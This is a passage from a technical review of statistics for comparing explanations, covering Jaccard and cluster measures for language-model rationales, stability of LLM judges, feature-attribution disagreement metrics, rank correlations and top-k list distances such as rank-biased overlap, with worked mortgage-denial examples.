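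The scores are consistent with each run selecting 20 constraints. If so, two lists with a Jaccard index of about 0.4 share 11 or 12 of their 20 items, so an index below one half can mean that more than half of each list matches. The mean also hides a lot of variation, since individual pairs of GPT-5.5 runs ranged from 0.143 to 0.667. The 435 pairs provide much less evidence than 435 independent pairs would, because one unusual run affects 29 of them. Resampling whole runs is therefore a better way to estimate the uncertainty than resampling pairs.

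A second summary is the share of runs that cite each factor, like the citation rates Matton and colleagues calculated for the nursing candidates. Unlike a mean over pairs, it shows which factors are stable.

The list of factors that a model cites in every run shrinks as the number of runs grows, so it isn't a fixed core of the model's reasons. A factor that a model cites 90% of the time, independently in each run, has a 35% chance of appearing in all of 10 runs and a 4% chance of appearing in all of 30. Two studies can compare these lists only if they used the same number of runs.

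Researchers can also group similar rationales into clusters and report the share of runs in the largest cluster. This share measures how common the most frequent type of rationale is, which the other summaries can miss.

### Two camps with the same average

Suppose two models each explain the same mortgage denial six times and cite three factors every time.

| Run | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
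| 1 | debt, employment, credit | employment, credit, collateral |
| 2 | debt, employment, credit | debt, credit, collateral |
| 3 | debt, employment, credit | debt, employment, collateral |
| 4 | collateral, cash, unverifiable | debt, employment, credit |
| 5 | collateral, cash, unverifiable | credit, collateral, cash |
| 6 | collateral, cash, unverifiable | debt, employment, cash |

Model X's rationales fall into two groups that share no factors. Of the 15 pairs of rationales, six have a Jaccard index of 1 and nine have an index of 0, for a mean of 0.40. Model Y's rationales vary from run to run, but any two share at least one factor. Ten pairs score 0.5 and five score 0.2, which also gives a mean of 0.40.

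| Summary | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index over pairs | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Factors cited in every run | none | none |
| Share of runs citing each factor | 50% for six factors | 67% for four factors, 33% for one |
| Largest cluster, identical lists only | 50% | 17% |
| Largest cluster, linking lists that score 0.5 or more | 50% | 100% |

An applicant assessed by Model X gets one of two unrelated explanations by chance. Neither the mean nor the citation rates show this, because six factors that each appeared at random in half the runs would have the same citation rates. A histogram of the pair scores would show the two groups of explanations, as would a count of how often each pair of factors appears together.

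Formulas that compare all the lists at once don't necessarily help. *Using adjusted local assortativity with Molecular Pixelation unveils colocalization of membrane proteins* uses one from ecology that generalizes the Dice coefficient to T lists: T/(T − 1) × (1 − number of distinct items / total length of the lists). Model X's six lists contain 18 citations of 6 distinct factors and score 0.80. Model Y's six contain 18 citations of 5 distinct factors and score 0.87.

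The last two rows of the table show how much a cluster share depends on the rule for joining lists. If only identical lists form a cluster, Model X looks more stable. If any two lists with a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 are linked, all of Model Y's runs end up in one cluster, because runs 5 and 6, which share only one factor, are each linked to other runs. Broder similarly notes that consecutive versions of a paper may be nearly the same, but version 100 is probably far from version 1.

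The choice of score also affects clustering. Under the overlap coefficient, a long rationale like C matches both A and B perfectly, which can put rationales that disagree in the same cluster. The Jaccard index limits this because 1 minus the index obeys the triangle inequality, while 1 minus the Dice coefficient does not. Under this inequality, two lists that are each close to a third can't be very far from each other.

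### Model judges of HR software

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, used a cluster share to test whether models that check other models' work give stable reasons. The study used two invented but realistic human-resources applications. One turned notes about an employee into a performance review, and the other wrote a "career vision statement" from a worker's history and goals. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, wrote 320 texts for 80 made-up employee profiles. The same four models then judged every text 90 times, with the temperature set to zero.

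For each text, a judge answered a set of yes/no questions and briefly justified each answer. Some questions had checkable answers, such as whether the review was at most 200 words long, while others called for judgment, such as whether its tone was constructive.

Shergadwala reduced each justification to a core item. For questions about word count, the item was the number, so "The text contains 155 words" became "155". For questions about required content, it was the quoted text. For questions about style, it was the whole justification without punctuation and common words. A clustering algorithm then grouped items whose embeddings were almost identical. "Reasoning stability" was the share of runs in the largest cluster.

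The verdicts hardly changed. Average agreement between runs was between 99.30% and 99.99%, depending on the application and the type of question. The justifications varied far more:

| What the judge checked | Core item | Runs in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | number | 19.4% |
| Length of the career statement | number | 29.8% |
| Career statement is action-oriented | stripped text | 35.2% |
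| Review avoids terms like "always" | stripped text | 46.5% |
| Review has exactly the two required fields | stripped text | 71.9% |
| Career statement has a punchy slogan | stripped text | 83.3% |
| Review includes two project examples | quotation | 95.9% |
| Growth section opens with the required phrase | quotation | 99.2% |

Shergadwala concludes that stable verdicts can hide fragile reasoning, and recommends leaving anything that code can verify, such as word counts, to code. The word-count result shows that the judges couldn't count reliably, but it is weaker evidence that their reasons changed. A judge that counts 155 words in one run and 156 in the next has passed the review for the same reason both times, that it is under the word limit. Shergadwala set the similarity threshold strictly so that "155" and "156" would fall into different clusters. With factor lists, both runs would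 probably be listed as "within the word limit" and count as a perfect match.

The same strict threshold applied to the style questions, where the core item made up most of the sentence. Shergadwala attributes their low scores to judges citing different examples, such as "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, which is a real change in evidence. But at this threshold, a reworded justification could also be put in a new cluster, so the 35% to 83% range for style questions probably reflects changes in both evidence and wording.

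The number of runs also affected the scores. For the 200-word limit, the largest cluster held 33% of runs in groups of five and 19% when all 90 were pooled. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since the largest cluster in a group of five can't hold less than 20% of the runs. For whether the review was valid JSON (a standard data format), the share rose from 69% to 88%, possibly because the extra runs supplied intermediate wordings that linked separate clusters, as happened with Model Y.

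Each question in this study also named the consideration in advance, so the judges never had to choose which factors mattered, whereas a model must choose them when it explains a loan denial. The percentages therefore describe how stable the evidence for a given factor is and don't estimate how often a model would cite the same factors.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found a similar pattern between models, whose justifications differed substantially even when they gave a text similar scores. It reports Jaccard similarity over the words in the justifications, so its values aren't comparable with those for factors.

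### How much agreement to expect

To judge whether a Jaccard index of 0.50 between two rationales is low, one can compare it with how much people's reasons vary when they make the same decision. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, for the task of deciding whether a French-language excerpt came from a news article or an opinion piece.

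Forty-two native French speakers, most of them journalism students, classified ten excerpts and highlighted the words that had led them to their decision, using three colors to show how important each word was. The researchers also trained 100 copies of CamemBERT, a small French language model, on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the random order in which each copy received them. CamemBERT doesn't write rationales, so the researchers scored the relevance of every word by tracing each prediction back through the network.

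The agreement score for each group, people or models, is the average correlation between each explanation and the mean of the others in that group. It was computed over the whole text and again over only the most important word in each explanation. The models agreed with one another more than people did on the whole text, but less on the most important word. Both groups agreed less on that word than on the whole text, though the drop was much larger for the models.

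Agreement between the models also varied with the type of text, leveling off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion as more words were included. People, however, were slightly more consistent on opinion pieces, perhaps because openly subjective language is easy for readers to spot and highlight.

When Bogaert and colleagues sorted the models' relevance scores into the four levels used for the human highlights, the models' agreement rose for the top word and fell for the whole text, bringing both closer to the human pattern. They caution that some of this may be an artifact, because grouping scores creates ties, which can raise a correlation by themselves.

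These figures are correlations over words, so a study of factor lists can't use 0.6 as a target for its Jaccard index. The 100 copies of CamemBERT were also separately trained models, not repeated runs of one model. The researchers drew the texts from the 16 out of 60 that all 26 students had classified the same way, so human agreement on borderline cases could well be lower.

Still, the study gives a reason to expect scores well below 1 even from people who agree on the answer. It also suggests comparing rationales at more than one depth, such as the first factor named and the full list, because these two comparisons gave opposite answers about who varied more. Feature agreement, a statistic from research on feature attributions, compares only the top items.

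One excerpt shows why such comparisons should include only explanations for the same label. All the people labeled it opinion, but 57 of the models labeled it news and 43 labeled it opinion. The words that most influenced the labels had almost no overlap between the two groups of models. Pooling all 100 explanations would have produced two separate groups like Model X's.

A closer human comparison for factor lists comes from *natural language inference*, a task in which people label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) assigned each annotator's explanation to categories of reasoning and calculated the average Jaccard index between the categories of four annotators. The results tentatively suggest that shared categories indicate similar meaning in explanations better than shared labels do.

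People don't always agree with themselves, either. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares the labels and reasons that the same annotators gave for text and for pictures. In one example, an annotator chose "contradiction" both times but for different reasons. In another, the label changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the annotator cited the same factor both times, which was whether anything established that the scene was in Colorado. The factor lists for those two decisions would have an overlap score of 1.00 despite the different labels.

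For models, the corresponding baseline is a second run of the same model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) measured how well a model's comments on an item identified other comments on the same item. The score, mean average precision, is 1 when the right comments always rank first. It was 0.92 to 0.95 for comments from another run of the same model, and for comments from a different model it was 0.80 to 0.84 for presidential actions and 0.74 to 0.80 for reforms. These scores measure whether comments are recognizably about the same item, which is easier than citing the same factors, but the same design would work for lists of factors.

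## Agreement statistics from feature-attribution studies

The set scores ignore the order of the factors and whether each one counted for or against the applicant. Researchers who study *feature attributions* have statistics for both. A feature attribution gives every input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. For a model that assesses loans, it might give the debt-to-income ratio +0.40, credit history +0.25 and income −0.10, where positive scores favor denial. LIME, a popular attribution method, makes many altered copies of the application, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Gradient methods use the model's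 internals to calculate how fast its output changes when each feature changes slightly.

Feature-attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues named this the *disagreement problem* in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024, first released in 2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists about what disagreement between explanations means in practice, turned the answers into six statistics, and used them to compare six attribution methods.

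### What data scientists count as disagreement

Most of the interviewees (84%) regularly ran into explanations that disagreed. They said two explanations disagree if they have different top features, put the top features in a different order, or give a top feature opposite directions. Some cared about particular features and saw a disagreement if, for example, salary mattered more than credit score in one explanation and less in the other.

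Nearly all of the feature-attribution studies rejected comparing raw scores, because different methods use different scales. LIME's scores are coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP's must add up to a total that depends on the prediction. A score of 0.4 from one method and 2.1 from another may indicate the same amount of influence.

Raw scores can also mislead when the scales match. Suppose one explanation gives three features the scores 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29, and another gives them 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. The straight-line distance between the two is only 0.03, but the explanations rank different features first. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the same point about this distance and uses it alongside the Jaccard index of the top features.

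The choice of measure matters in real data too. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained up to 100 small neural networks on each of four datasets, changing only the random starting parameters. They compared the networks' explanations by top features and by distance. In most cases one measure showed far more disagreement than the other, but which one depended on the dataset and attribution method.

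### Six statistics and their formulas

Four of the statistics compare only the k most important features in each explanation, where the researcher chooses k. Importance is the absolute value of a feature's score, so −0.40 ranks above +0.25. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of n features, which can include every feature.

The table applies the statistics to rationales A and B from the denied mortgage, with k = 3 and order of mention as a proxy for importance. In order, A cites debt, credit history and employment history, and B cites credit history, debt and collateral.

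| Statistic | Formula | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-k lists / k | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | features in both top-k lists at the same position / k | 0 |
| Sign agreement | features in both top-k lists with the same sign / k | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | features in both top-k lists at the same position with the same sign / k | 0 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks | – |
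| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same relative order / (n(n − 1)/2) | – |

Feature agreement is the Dice coefficient for two lists of length k. Rank agreement is 0 because the two shared factors swap places. Both factors count toward denial in each rationale, so sign agreement is 2/3. If B had called the applicant's debts manageable, sign agreement would fall to 1/3 and feature agreement would stay at 2/3. The last two rows are blank because A doesn't rank collateral and B doesn't rank employment history.

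Rank agreement is very strict. If one explanation ranks its top five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks a new feature first, followed by 1, 2, 3, 4, they share four of five features but none at the same position, so their feature agreement is 0.8 and their rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried a less strict version, *weighted rank agreement*, in which each shared feature counts as 1 − (difference in rank / k). These two lists then score 0.64, and A and B score 0.44 instead of 0.

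When there are no ties, doubling the pairwise rank agreement and subtracting 1 gives *Kendall's tau*, a rank correlation that subtracts the share of pairs in opposite order from the share in the same order. Two unrelated rankings agree on about half the pairs, so their pairwise rank agreement is near 0.5 and their correlation is near 0. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of models that summarize text, reports a pairwise rank agreement of 0.54 between LIME and an explanation from the model's attention weights. That is only slightly higher than unrelated rankings would score, and their Spearman correlation was 0.1.

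### Defendants, borrowers and news stories

Krishna and colleagues applied the statistics to LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and four gradient methods, which make 15 pairs. The models were small and none wrote text, so the results are mainly of historical interest to anyone studying language models, though they do show how the statistics behave.

The first dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features, including age, number of prior crimes and time spent in jail. The researchers trained models to predict whether a commercial algorithm had rated a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. For a neural network with k = 5, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be slightly higher than the other statistics. However, feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, because two lists of five features out of seven must share at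 least three, and random lists would average 0.71. Krishna and colleagues treated anything below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement.

Rank correlation over all seven features varied widely from defendant to defendant. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 14 had a negative correlation for more than one defendant, meaning that the two methods' feature rankings were closer to opposite than to identical in those cases.

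Rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell as k grew, because features are less likely to hold exactly the same position in longer lists. Feature agreement must reach 1 when k equals the total number of features, since both lists then contain every feature. Reporting it at a large k can therefore make two explanations look similar when they order the features very differently.

Attribution methods often disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset that describes borrowers by 20 features, than on COMPAS. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were lower on German Credit whether the lists held the top 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features allow more possible orders and signs, which makes a match less likely. The number of features can't be the full explanation, however, because they saw no drastic change when they extended the comparison to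 datasets with up to 128 features. On the largest of these datasets, though, LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods.

Agreement was lower for text. The researchers trained a network to sort news stories into four categories, treating every word as a feature. They set k to 11, about a quarter of the words in an average text. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average about one of the top 11 words, at most, held the same position in both lists. Even two closely related gradient methods had a feature agreement of 0.61. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11. For images, agreement depended heavily on whether the features were whole regions or single pixels.

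Some pairs of methods agreed much better than others. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at points around the input. It disagreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input. This isn't surprising, because the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things. For example, if a small rise in a borrower's debt would sharply raise the risk of denial, debt has a large gradient. But if the borrower's debt is close to the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes little of the prediction to it.

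*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this a general objection to the disagreement problem, arguing that disagreement is informative only when the methods share settings such as the baseline and the way they alter the input. It argues that agreement would be strange in the most commonly reported cases. It proposes first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The same check makes sense for rationales. If one prompt is a request for the main reasons for a denial and another is a request for what the applicant should change, a low agreement score may only reflect that difference.

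Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study in which 25 people, about half of them from the original interviews, compared pairs of COMPAS explanations. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly according to the statistics, and in 68% of responses participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, many fell back on the method's reputation or their own intuition. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, in 7.0%. An agreement statistic doesn't help with this choice, since it is the same whichever explanation is better.

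### Near-ties and Pearson's correlation

Ranks show the order of scores but not the gaps between them. A feature that scores 0.051 ranks above another whether the other scores 0.050 or 0.001. Because most words in a text matter very little, the order of many low, nearly equal scores can determine the rank correlation.

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) measured agreement between attribution methods with Kendall's tau. The study compared five methods on two models and excluded from the averages any pair in which one method was built on the other. The mean tau was 0.43 for a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small model related to today's language models.

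*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), a later paper by the same researchers, Neely, Schouten and colleagues, describes a movie review for which the methods' average Kendall's tau was 0.01, even though nearly all of them highlighted the word "technically" and the highlighted texts looked roughly alike. Rank correlations also give the top of the list no extra weight. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) illustrates this with the alphabet, where swapping a and b lowers both Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho by exactly as much as swapping y and z.

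Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that rank correlation is the wrong statistic for this purpose. They give an invented example in which two methods explain why a model classed a sentence as positive:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

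Both methods attribute the prediction almost entirely to "great". The seven words form 21 pairs. The six pairs that include "great" are in the same order under both methods, and the other 15 are reversed, so tau is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43. A reader who saw only this number would think that the methods nearly contradicted each other.

Jukić and colleagues propose *Pearson's correlation* instead, which uses the scores themselves:

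r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are a word's scores under the two methods, and x̄ and ȳ are the methods' average scores. Changing the units of either method's scores doesn't change r, so using r avoids much of the scale problem that the data scientists worried about. In the example, r is 0.99.

Jukić and colleagues then computed both statistics for four attribution methods on four sets of texts. Pearson's correlation was higher in every comparison except those where the two methods matched perfectly. When they used Integrated Gradients and the related method Grad-SHAP to explain how DistilBERT separated subjective from objective movie snippets, tau was 0.36 and r was 0.58. They take the higher values as a sign that rank correlation had been penalizing trivial differences.

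The two statistics aren't on the same scale, which weakens that inference. If two sets of scores jointly follow a normal distribution, tau equals (2/π) × arcsin(r), so an r of 0.58 would correspond to a tau of 0.39 even without an unusual number of near-ties. Attribution scores aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the difference in scale may explain most of the gap between 0.36 and 0.58. Disagreement also remained under Pearson's correlation, which was only 0.21 between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, another attribution method, on the same task and model. Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson's and Spearman's correlations in their 2022 study and reported results similar to those for tau.

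*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal workings of diffusion models, provides more direct evidence that near-ties can lower rank correlation in practice. It compared predicted influences between features with measured ones. For features that process text, the median Pearson correlation was 0.76 and the median Spearman correlation was 0.56. Predictions matched measurements well for the strongest influences, but noise determined the order among pairs with similar predictions, which lowered only the Spearman correlation.

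Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness, because one very large score can determine it. In the example, r is 0.99 for all seven words but −1 without "great". If the other six words mattered, the 0.99 would hide a complete reversal. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) shows that r is also unstable when all the scores are nearly equal, since a tiny change in the scores can then change r a lot.

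Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, give a pair of explanations with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. The researchers rank features by magnitude, and each feature has the same magnitude in both explanations, so the ranks match perfectly. The low Pearson correlation must come from the signs. They present this as a case where Pearson's correlation misses a kind of agreement that people would recognize, and they use both correlations when training networks whose explanations agree. For a loan decision, though, the low Pearson score seems more accurate, because two explanations that give income equal weight but opposite signs differ on whether income helped or hurt the application.

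Reporting both Pearson's r and Kendall's tau is probably the best option when real scores are available. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on judging machine translation, recommends using both when the size of the scores and their order both matter. A high r with a low tau would suggest that the methods agree on a few dominant features and differ on the rest.

### What a written rationale leaves out

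These statistics assume that both explanations cover the same features. Two attribution methods applied to a model with 20 inputs will score the same 20 inputs, with the same names. Free-text rationales have no such shared set unless researchers impose a closed list of factors. Rationales can also cite something that was never an input, such as the state of the local economy.

Both kinds of correlation also need a score or rank for every feature. An attribution gives an unimportant feature a score near zero, while a rationale usually leaves it out. Rationale A doesn't mention collateral, perhaps because the house was worth plenty, because its value made no difference to the decision, or because the model stopped after three reasons. A researcher who gives collateral a score of zero is assuming that it made no difference. Pearson's correlation is harder to apply to rationales than the rank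 statistics, because the text rarely indicates how much more one factor mattered than another. It therefore can't solve the problem of near-ties for rationales. If debt and credit history had almost equal influence on the decision in A, their order in the text may be arbitrary, and a researcher can't tell this from the list.

The four top-k statistics need fewer scores but require a fixed k. Even with complete scores, choosing k can be awkward. In the *Rashomon* example, feature agreement is 1.00 for k = 1, falls to 0.25 for k = 4 and returns to 1.00 for k = 7. Neely and colleagues note that k is hard to set systematically across models, tasks and datasets. With rationales, k is effectively the number of factors the model cites, which may differ each time. To compare A with C at k = 3, a researcher has to decide which three of C's six factors come first, and at k = 6, A's list is too short.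 Researchers can ask for exactly three factors, as Pawar and colleagues did, but a model with only one real reason would then have to add two more.

The sign is the easiest of these to recover because it is often explicit in the rationale, where an extractor can record whether a factor hurt or helped the applicant. Denial codes all count toward denial, so their sign agreement always equals their feature agreement. The sign is harder to recover from a bare phrase such as "length of residence" or from a rationale that weighs strengths against weaknesses without specifying which side each factor was on. Researchers have nevertheless applied Krishna's statistics to explanations written by language models, for example in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). For ordinary prose rationales, they first have to decide what to use in place of the missing scores.

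## Rank and direction when a rationale gives no weights

When prose rationales give no weights, researchers who want to compare factor rankings can use the order in which the text mentions the factors, ask the model to rank them, or have an extractor infer a ranking.

### Order of mention

Recording the order of mention takes no extra work, because the extractor already has to find each factor in the text. It also leaves little room for the extractor's own judgment. But it only works as a ranking if models put the most important factor first, and the order often has other causes. A rationale may follow the layout of the application form, or cover the applicant's strengths before the problem: "The applicant has a steady income and a long work history, but debt payments take up 48% of that income." Debt comes last here, although it is the only reason for the denial.

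Chance also affects the order of the factors, since a random draw early in the text can determine which one comes first. An extractor can look for phrases that signal importance, such as "above all", but many rationales have none.

### Rankings and scores on request

Researchers can instead ask the model to rank its factors or give each one a score. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) had ChatGPT judge 100 sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative and score every word from −1 to 1, either before or after giving its verdict. The researchers used Krishna's six statistics to compare these scores with those from LIME and *occlusion*, which measures how much the prediction changes when one word is deleted. Every pair of explanations disagreed strongly.

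ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2023, so the result is mostly of historical interest. However, most words had the same score as other words in their sentence, a flaw that could affect any such study. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 different scores per sentence when it explained first and 5.69 when it decided first. Occlusion scored 82.6% of words exactly zero when ChatGPT explained first and 54.5% when it decided first. Any strict ranking of the words is therefore largely arbitrary, and some of the measured disagreement may come from these ties.

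Asking a model for scores may also change its decision. ChatGPT classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a decision, and 80% to 88% when it also had to give an explanation.

Whether a list's order reflects importance also depends on the wording of the prompt. In a shorter version of the prompt, the researchers asked for the most significant words, ordered from most to least positive in sentiment, so the most damning word in a negative review would come last. They treated these lists as unordered, but someone who took the order for importance would have read some of them backwards.

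Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested newer models on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. Three models scored how much each field of the records, such as the product name or the price, contributed to the decision. Each model did this under three prompts: one with only the instructions, one that also told the model to reason in steps, and one that included ten worked examples with explanations.

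The researchers ranked the fields by score and compared the rankings from different prompts using Kendall's tau. ChatGPT-5 had an average tau of about 0.6, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B often scored no higher than 0.5, though usually above zero. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means two rankings put 80% of pairs of fields in the same order. The temperature was zero, and the study's average results varied by less than 5% between repeated runs, so the prompts probably account for most of the difference between rankings.

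Teofili and colleagues also had the models score individual words. They averaged the word scores within each field and compared the resulting ranking of fields with the one the models gave directly. The correlation was often close to zero. Averaging may explain some of this, because one decisive word, such as a model number, raises the average only slightly in a long product title. Even so, a model's ranking of "finances" against "employment" may not match its ranking of the specific facts under each heading.

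A requested ranking is also a separate text from the rationale. When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had arrived at their scores, the models described quite different procedures. A model may write a rationale mostly about debt and then rank credit history first, and a reader can't tell from the ranking which to believe.

### Rankings that an extractor infers

An extractor can rank the factors in an existing text without changing the decision. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, a study of choices with no right answer. Models chose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities, and the researchers asked for each choice in 50 different ways, such as "Which of these two names do you prefer?" The models answered with only the chosen item, so the reasons had to come from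 the *thinking trace*, the text a model writes before answering.

A second model read each trace and produced two lists. The first contained every factor in the trace, in order of mention. The second contained only the factors "demonstrably used in the final decision", with the most influential first. The extractor had to name factors consistently and in a few words, such as "Larger" or "Prime". The researchers still had to merge duplicates by hand for the numbers task. They then calculated how often each factor came first in the second list under each wording of the question. The most important factors differed between wordings. For baby names, the traces often cited sound, cultural associations and how modern a name seemed.

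With both lists, a researcher can check how often the extractor ranks the first-mentioned factor highest. But the extractor has to judge importance even when the trace gives no indication of it. For example, a trace might mention that 811 is larger and that it is prime, then give 811 as the choice without indicating which factor mattered more. The extractor might then rank the factors by order of mention, or by its own assumptions about what usually matters. Ranking the same traces twice, as with the re-extraction ceiling for factor lists, would show how repeatable these judgments are.

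Merging duplicates also changes the ranks. If a list begins with "Larger", "Higher" and "Prime", merging the first two moves "Prime" from third place to second. If the two names stay separate, each gets only some of the first places, and a less common factor may end up with the most.

### Kendall's tau on two short lists

Even with a reliable ranking, ordinary rank correlation doesn't suit short lists with different members. Rationale A from the denied mortgage cites debt, credit history and employment history, in that order, and B cites credit history, debt and collateral. The two shared factors, debt and credit history, are in opposite order, so Kendall's tau for them is −1. This is the score for complete reversal, even though the rationales share two of their three factors.

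Tau can only be −1 or 1 when two rationales share two factors, and it is undefined when they share only one. It also excludes factors that appear in only one of the rationales, so two rationales with ten factors each would score 1 if they had only two in common and put those two in the same order.

Giving the missing factors a rank doesn't fully solve the problem, because tau then depends on which factors the ranking covers. If each rationale's missing factor goes in fourth place, the two lists agree on four of the six pairs, and tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If the ranking covers all nine denial codes, with the uncited ones tied for last place, tau corrected for ties is 0.57. The score rises because both lists rank debt and credit history above the five codes that neither rationale cites.

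Some studies avoid the problem by using different scores for different lists. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) mainly uses overlap when a model names its top four features and uses Kendall's tau only when the model ranks every feature.

### A penalty for missing factors

Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, adapted Kendall's method to lists that contain only the top k items. They developed it for search engines, whose first pages of results rarely contain exactly the same sites. Their version assumes that any item missing from a list ranks below everything on it. It takes every pair of items that appear in either list and adds up a penalty for each, where q is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses:

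| Where the two factors appear | Penalty | Pairs in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors in both lists | 0 if in the same order, 1 if not | debt and credit history: 1 |
| Both in one list, only one of them in the other | 0 if the shared factor ranks higher, 1 if it ranks lower | debt or credit history with employment or collateral: 0 for all four pairs |
| Each in a different list | 1 | employment and collateral: 1 |
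| Both in one list, neither in the other | q | none |

The total is the distance between the lists, which is 2 for A and B. There is also a direct formula, where z is the number of shared factors:

K = (k − z)((2 + q)k − qz + 1 − q) + swapped shared pairs − sum of the ranks of the unshared factors

For A and B, this gives 7 + 1 − (3 + 3) = 2.

The last row of the table requires a choice because the second list doesn't show the order of two factors it leaves out. Fagin and colleagues call q = 0 the optimistic approach, since it assumes no disagreement, and q = 1/2 the neutral one. The neutral distance equals the average distance over all the ways of completing each list with the items that appear only in the other.

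To turn the distance into a similarity, a researcher can divide it by the distance between two lists with nothing in common and subtract the result from 1. For k = 3, this maximum distance is 9 when q = 0 and 12 when q = 1/2. The distance between A and B is 2 in both cases, so their similarity is 0.78 when q = 0 and 0.83 when q = 1/2, a difference due entirely to the scaling. Studies should therefore report q and the scaling method.

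The distance also violates the triangle inequality. Suppose one rationale cites debt then credit history, a second cites debt then collateral, and a third cites collateral then employment. The first and second are 1 apart and the second and third are 2 apart, but the first and third are at least 4 apart. This can cause problems when researchers cluster many runs.

Fagin and colleagues give an alternative that does satisfy the inequality. It is based on *Spearman's footrule*, which adds up the differences between each item's two ranks. An item missing from one list gets a fixed rank there, usually k + 1. Each of the four factors differs by one rank between A and B, so the distance is 4 out of a possible 12, which gives a similarity of 0.67.

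Both methods assume that any item missing from a list ranks below every item on it. This assumption is safer for search results, where a site on the second page does rank below those on the first, than for rationales, which may leave out a factor that mattered more than one they include.

### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, took a different approach. They wanted a score that could handle lists with different members and would give more weight to the top. Their *rank-biased overlap*, or RBO, compares the first item in each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. At each depth d, the agreement A_d is the number of shared items divided by d. RBO is a weighted average of these values:

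RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

The *persistence*, p, is between 0 and 1. It can be thought of as the probability that a reader goes on from each factor to the next, in which case the reader reads 1/(1 − p) factors on average. A low p puts most of the weight on the first factor.

Rationales A and B begin with different factors, so their agreement at depth 1 is 0. Their first two factors are the same but in reverse order, so their agreement at depth 2 is 1. At depth 3 they share two factors out of three. The formula sums over infinitely many depths, but the lists have only three factors, so the usual solution is to assume that the last agreement, 2/3, holds at every later depth. The sum then simplifies to p − p²/3. If p is 2/3, so that the imagined reader reads three factors on average, RBO is 0.52.

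If B had listed debt before credit history, RBO would be 1 − p²/3, or 0.85 when p is 2/3. Swapping the first two factors therefore lowers the score by 1 − p. A researcher who sets p to 0.9 is deciding that the swap should lower the score by 0.10, and one who sets it to 2/3 is deciding that it should lower the score by 0.33.

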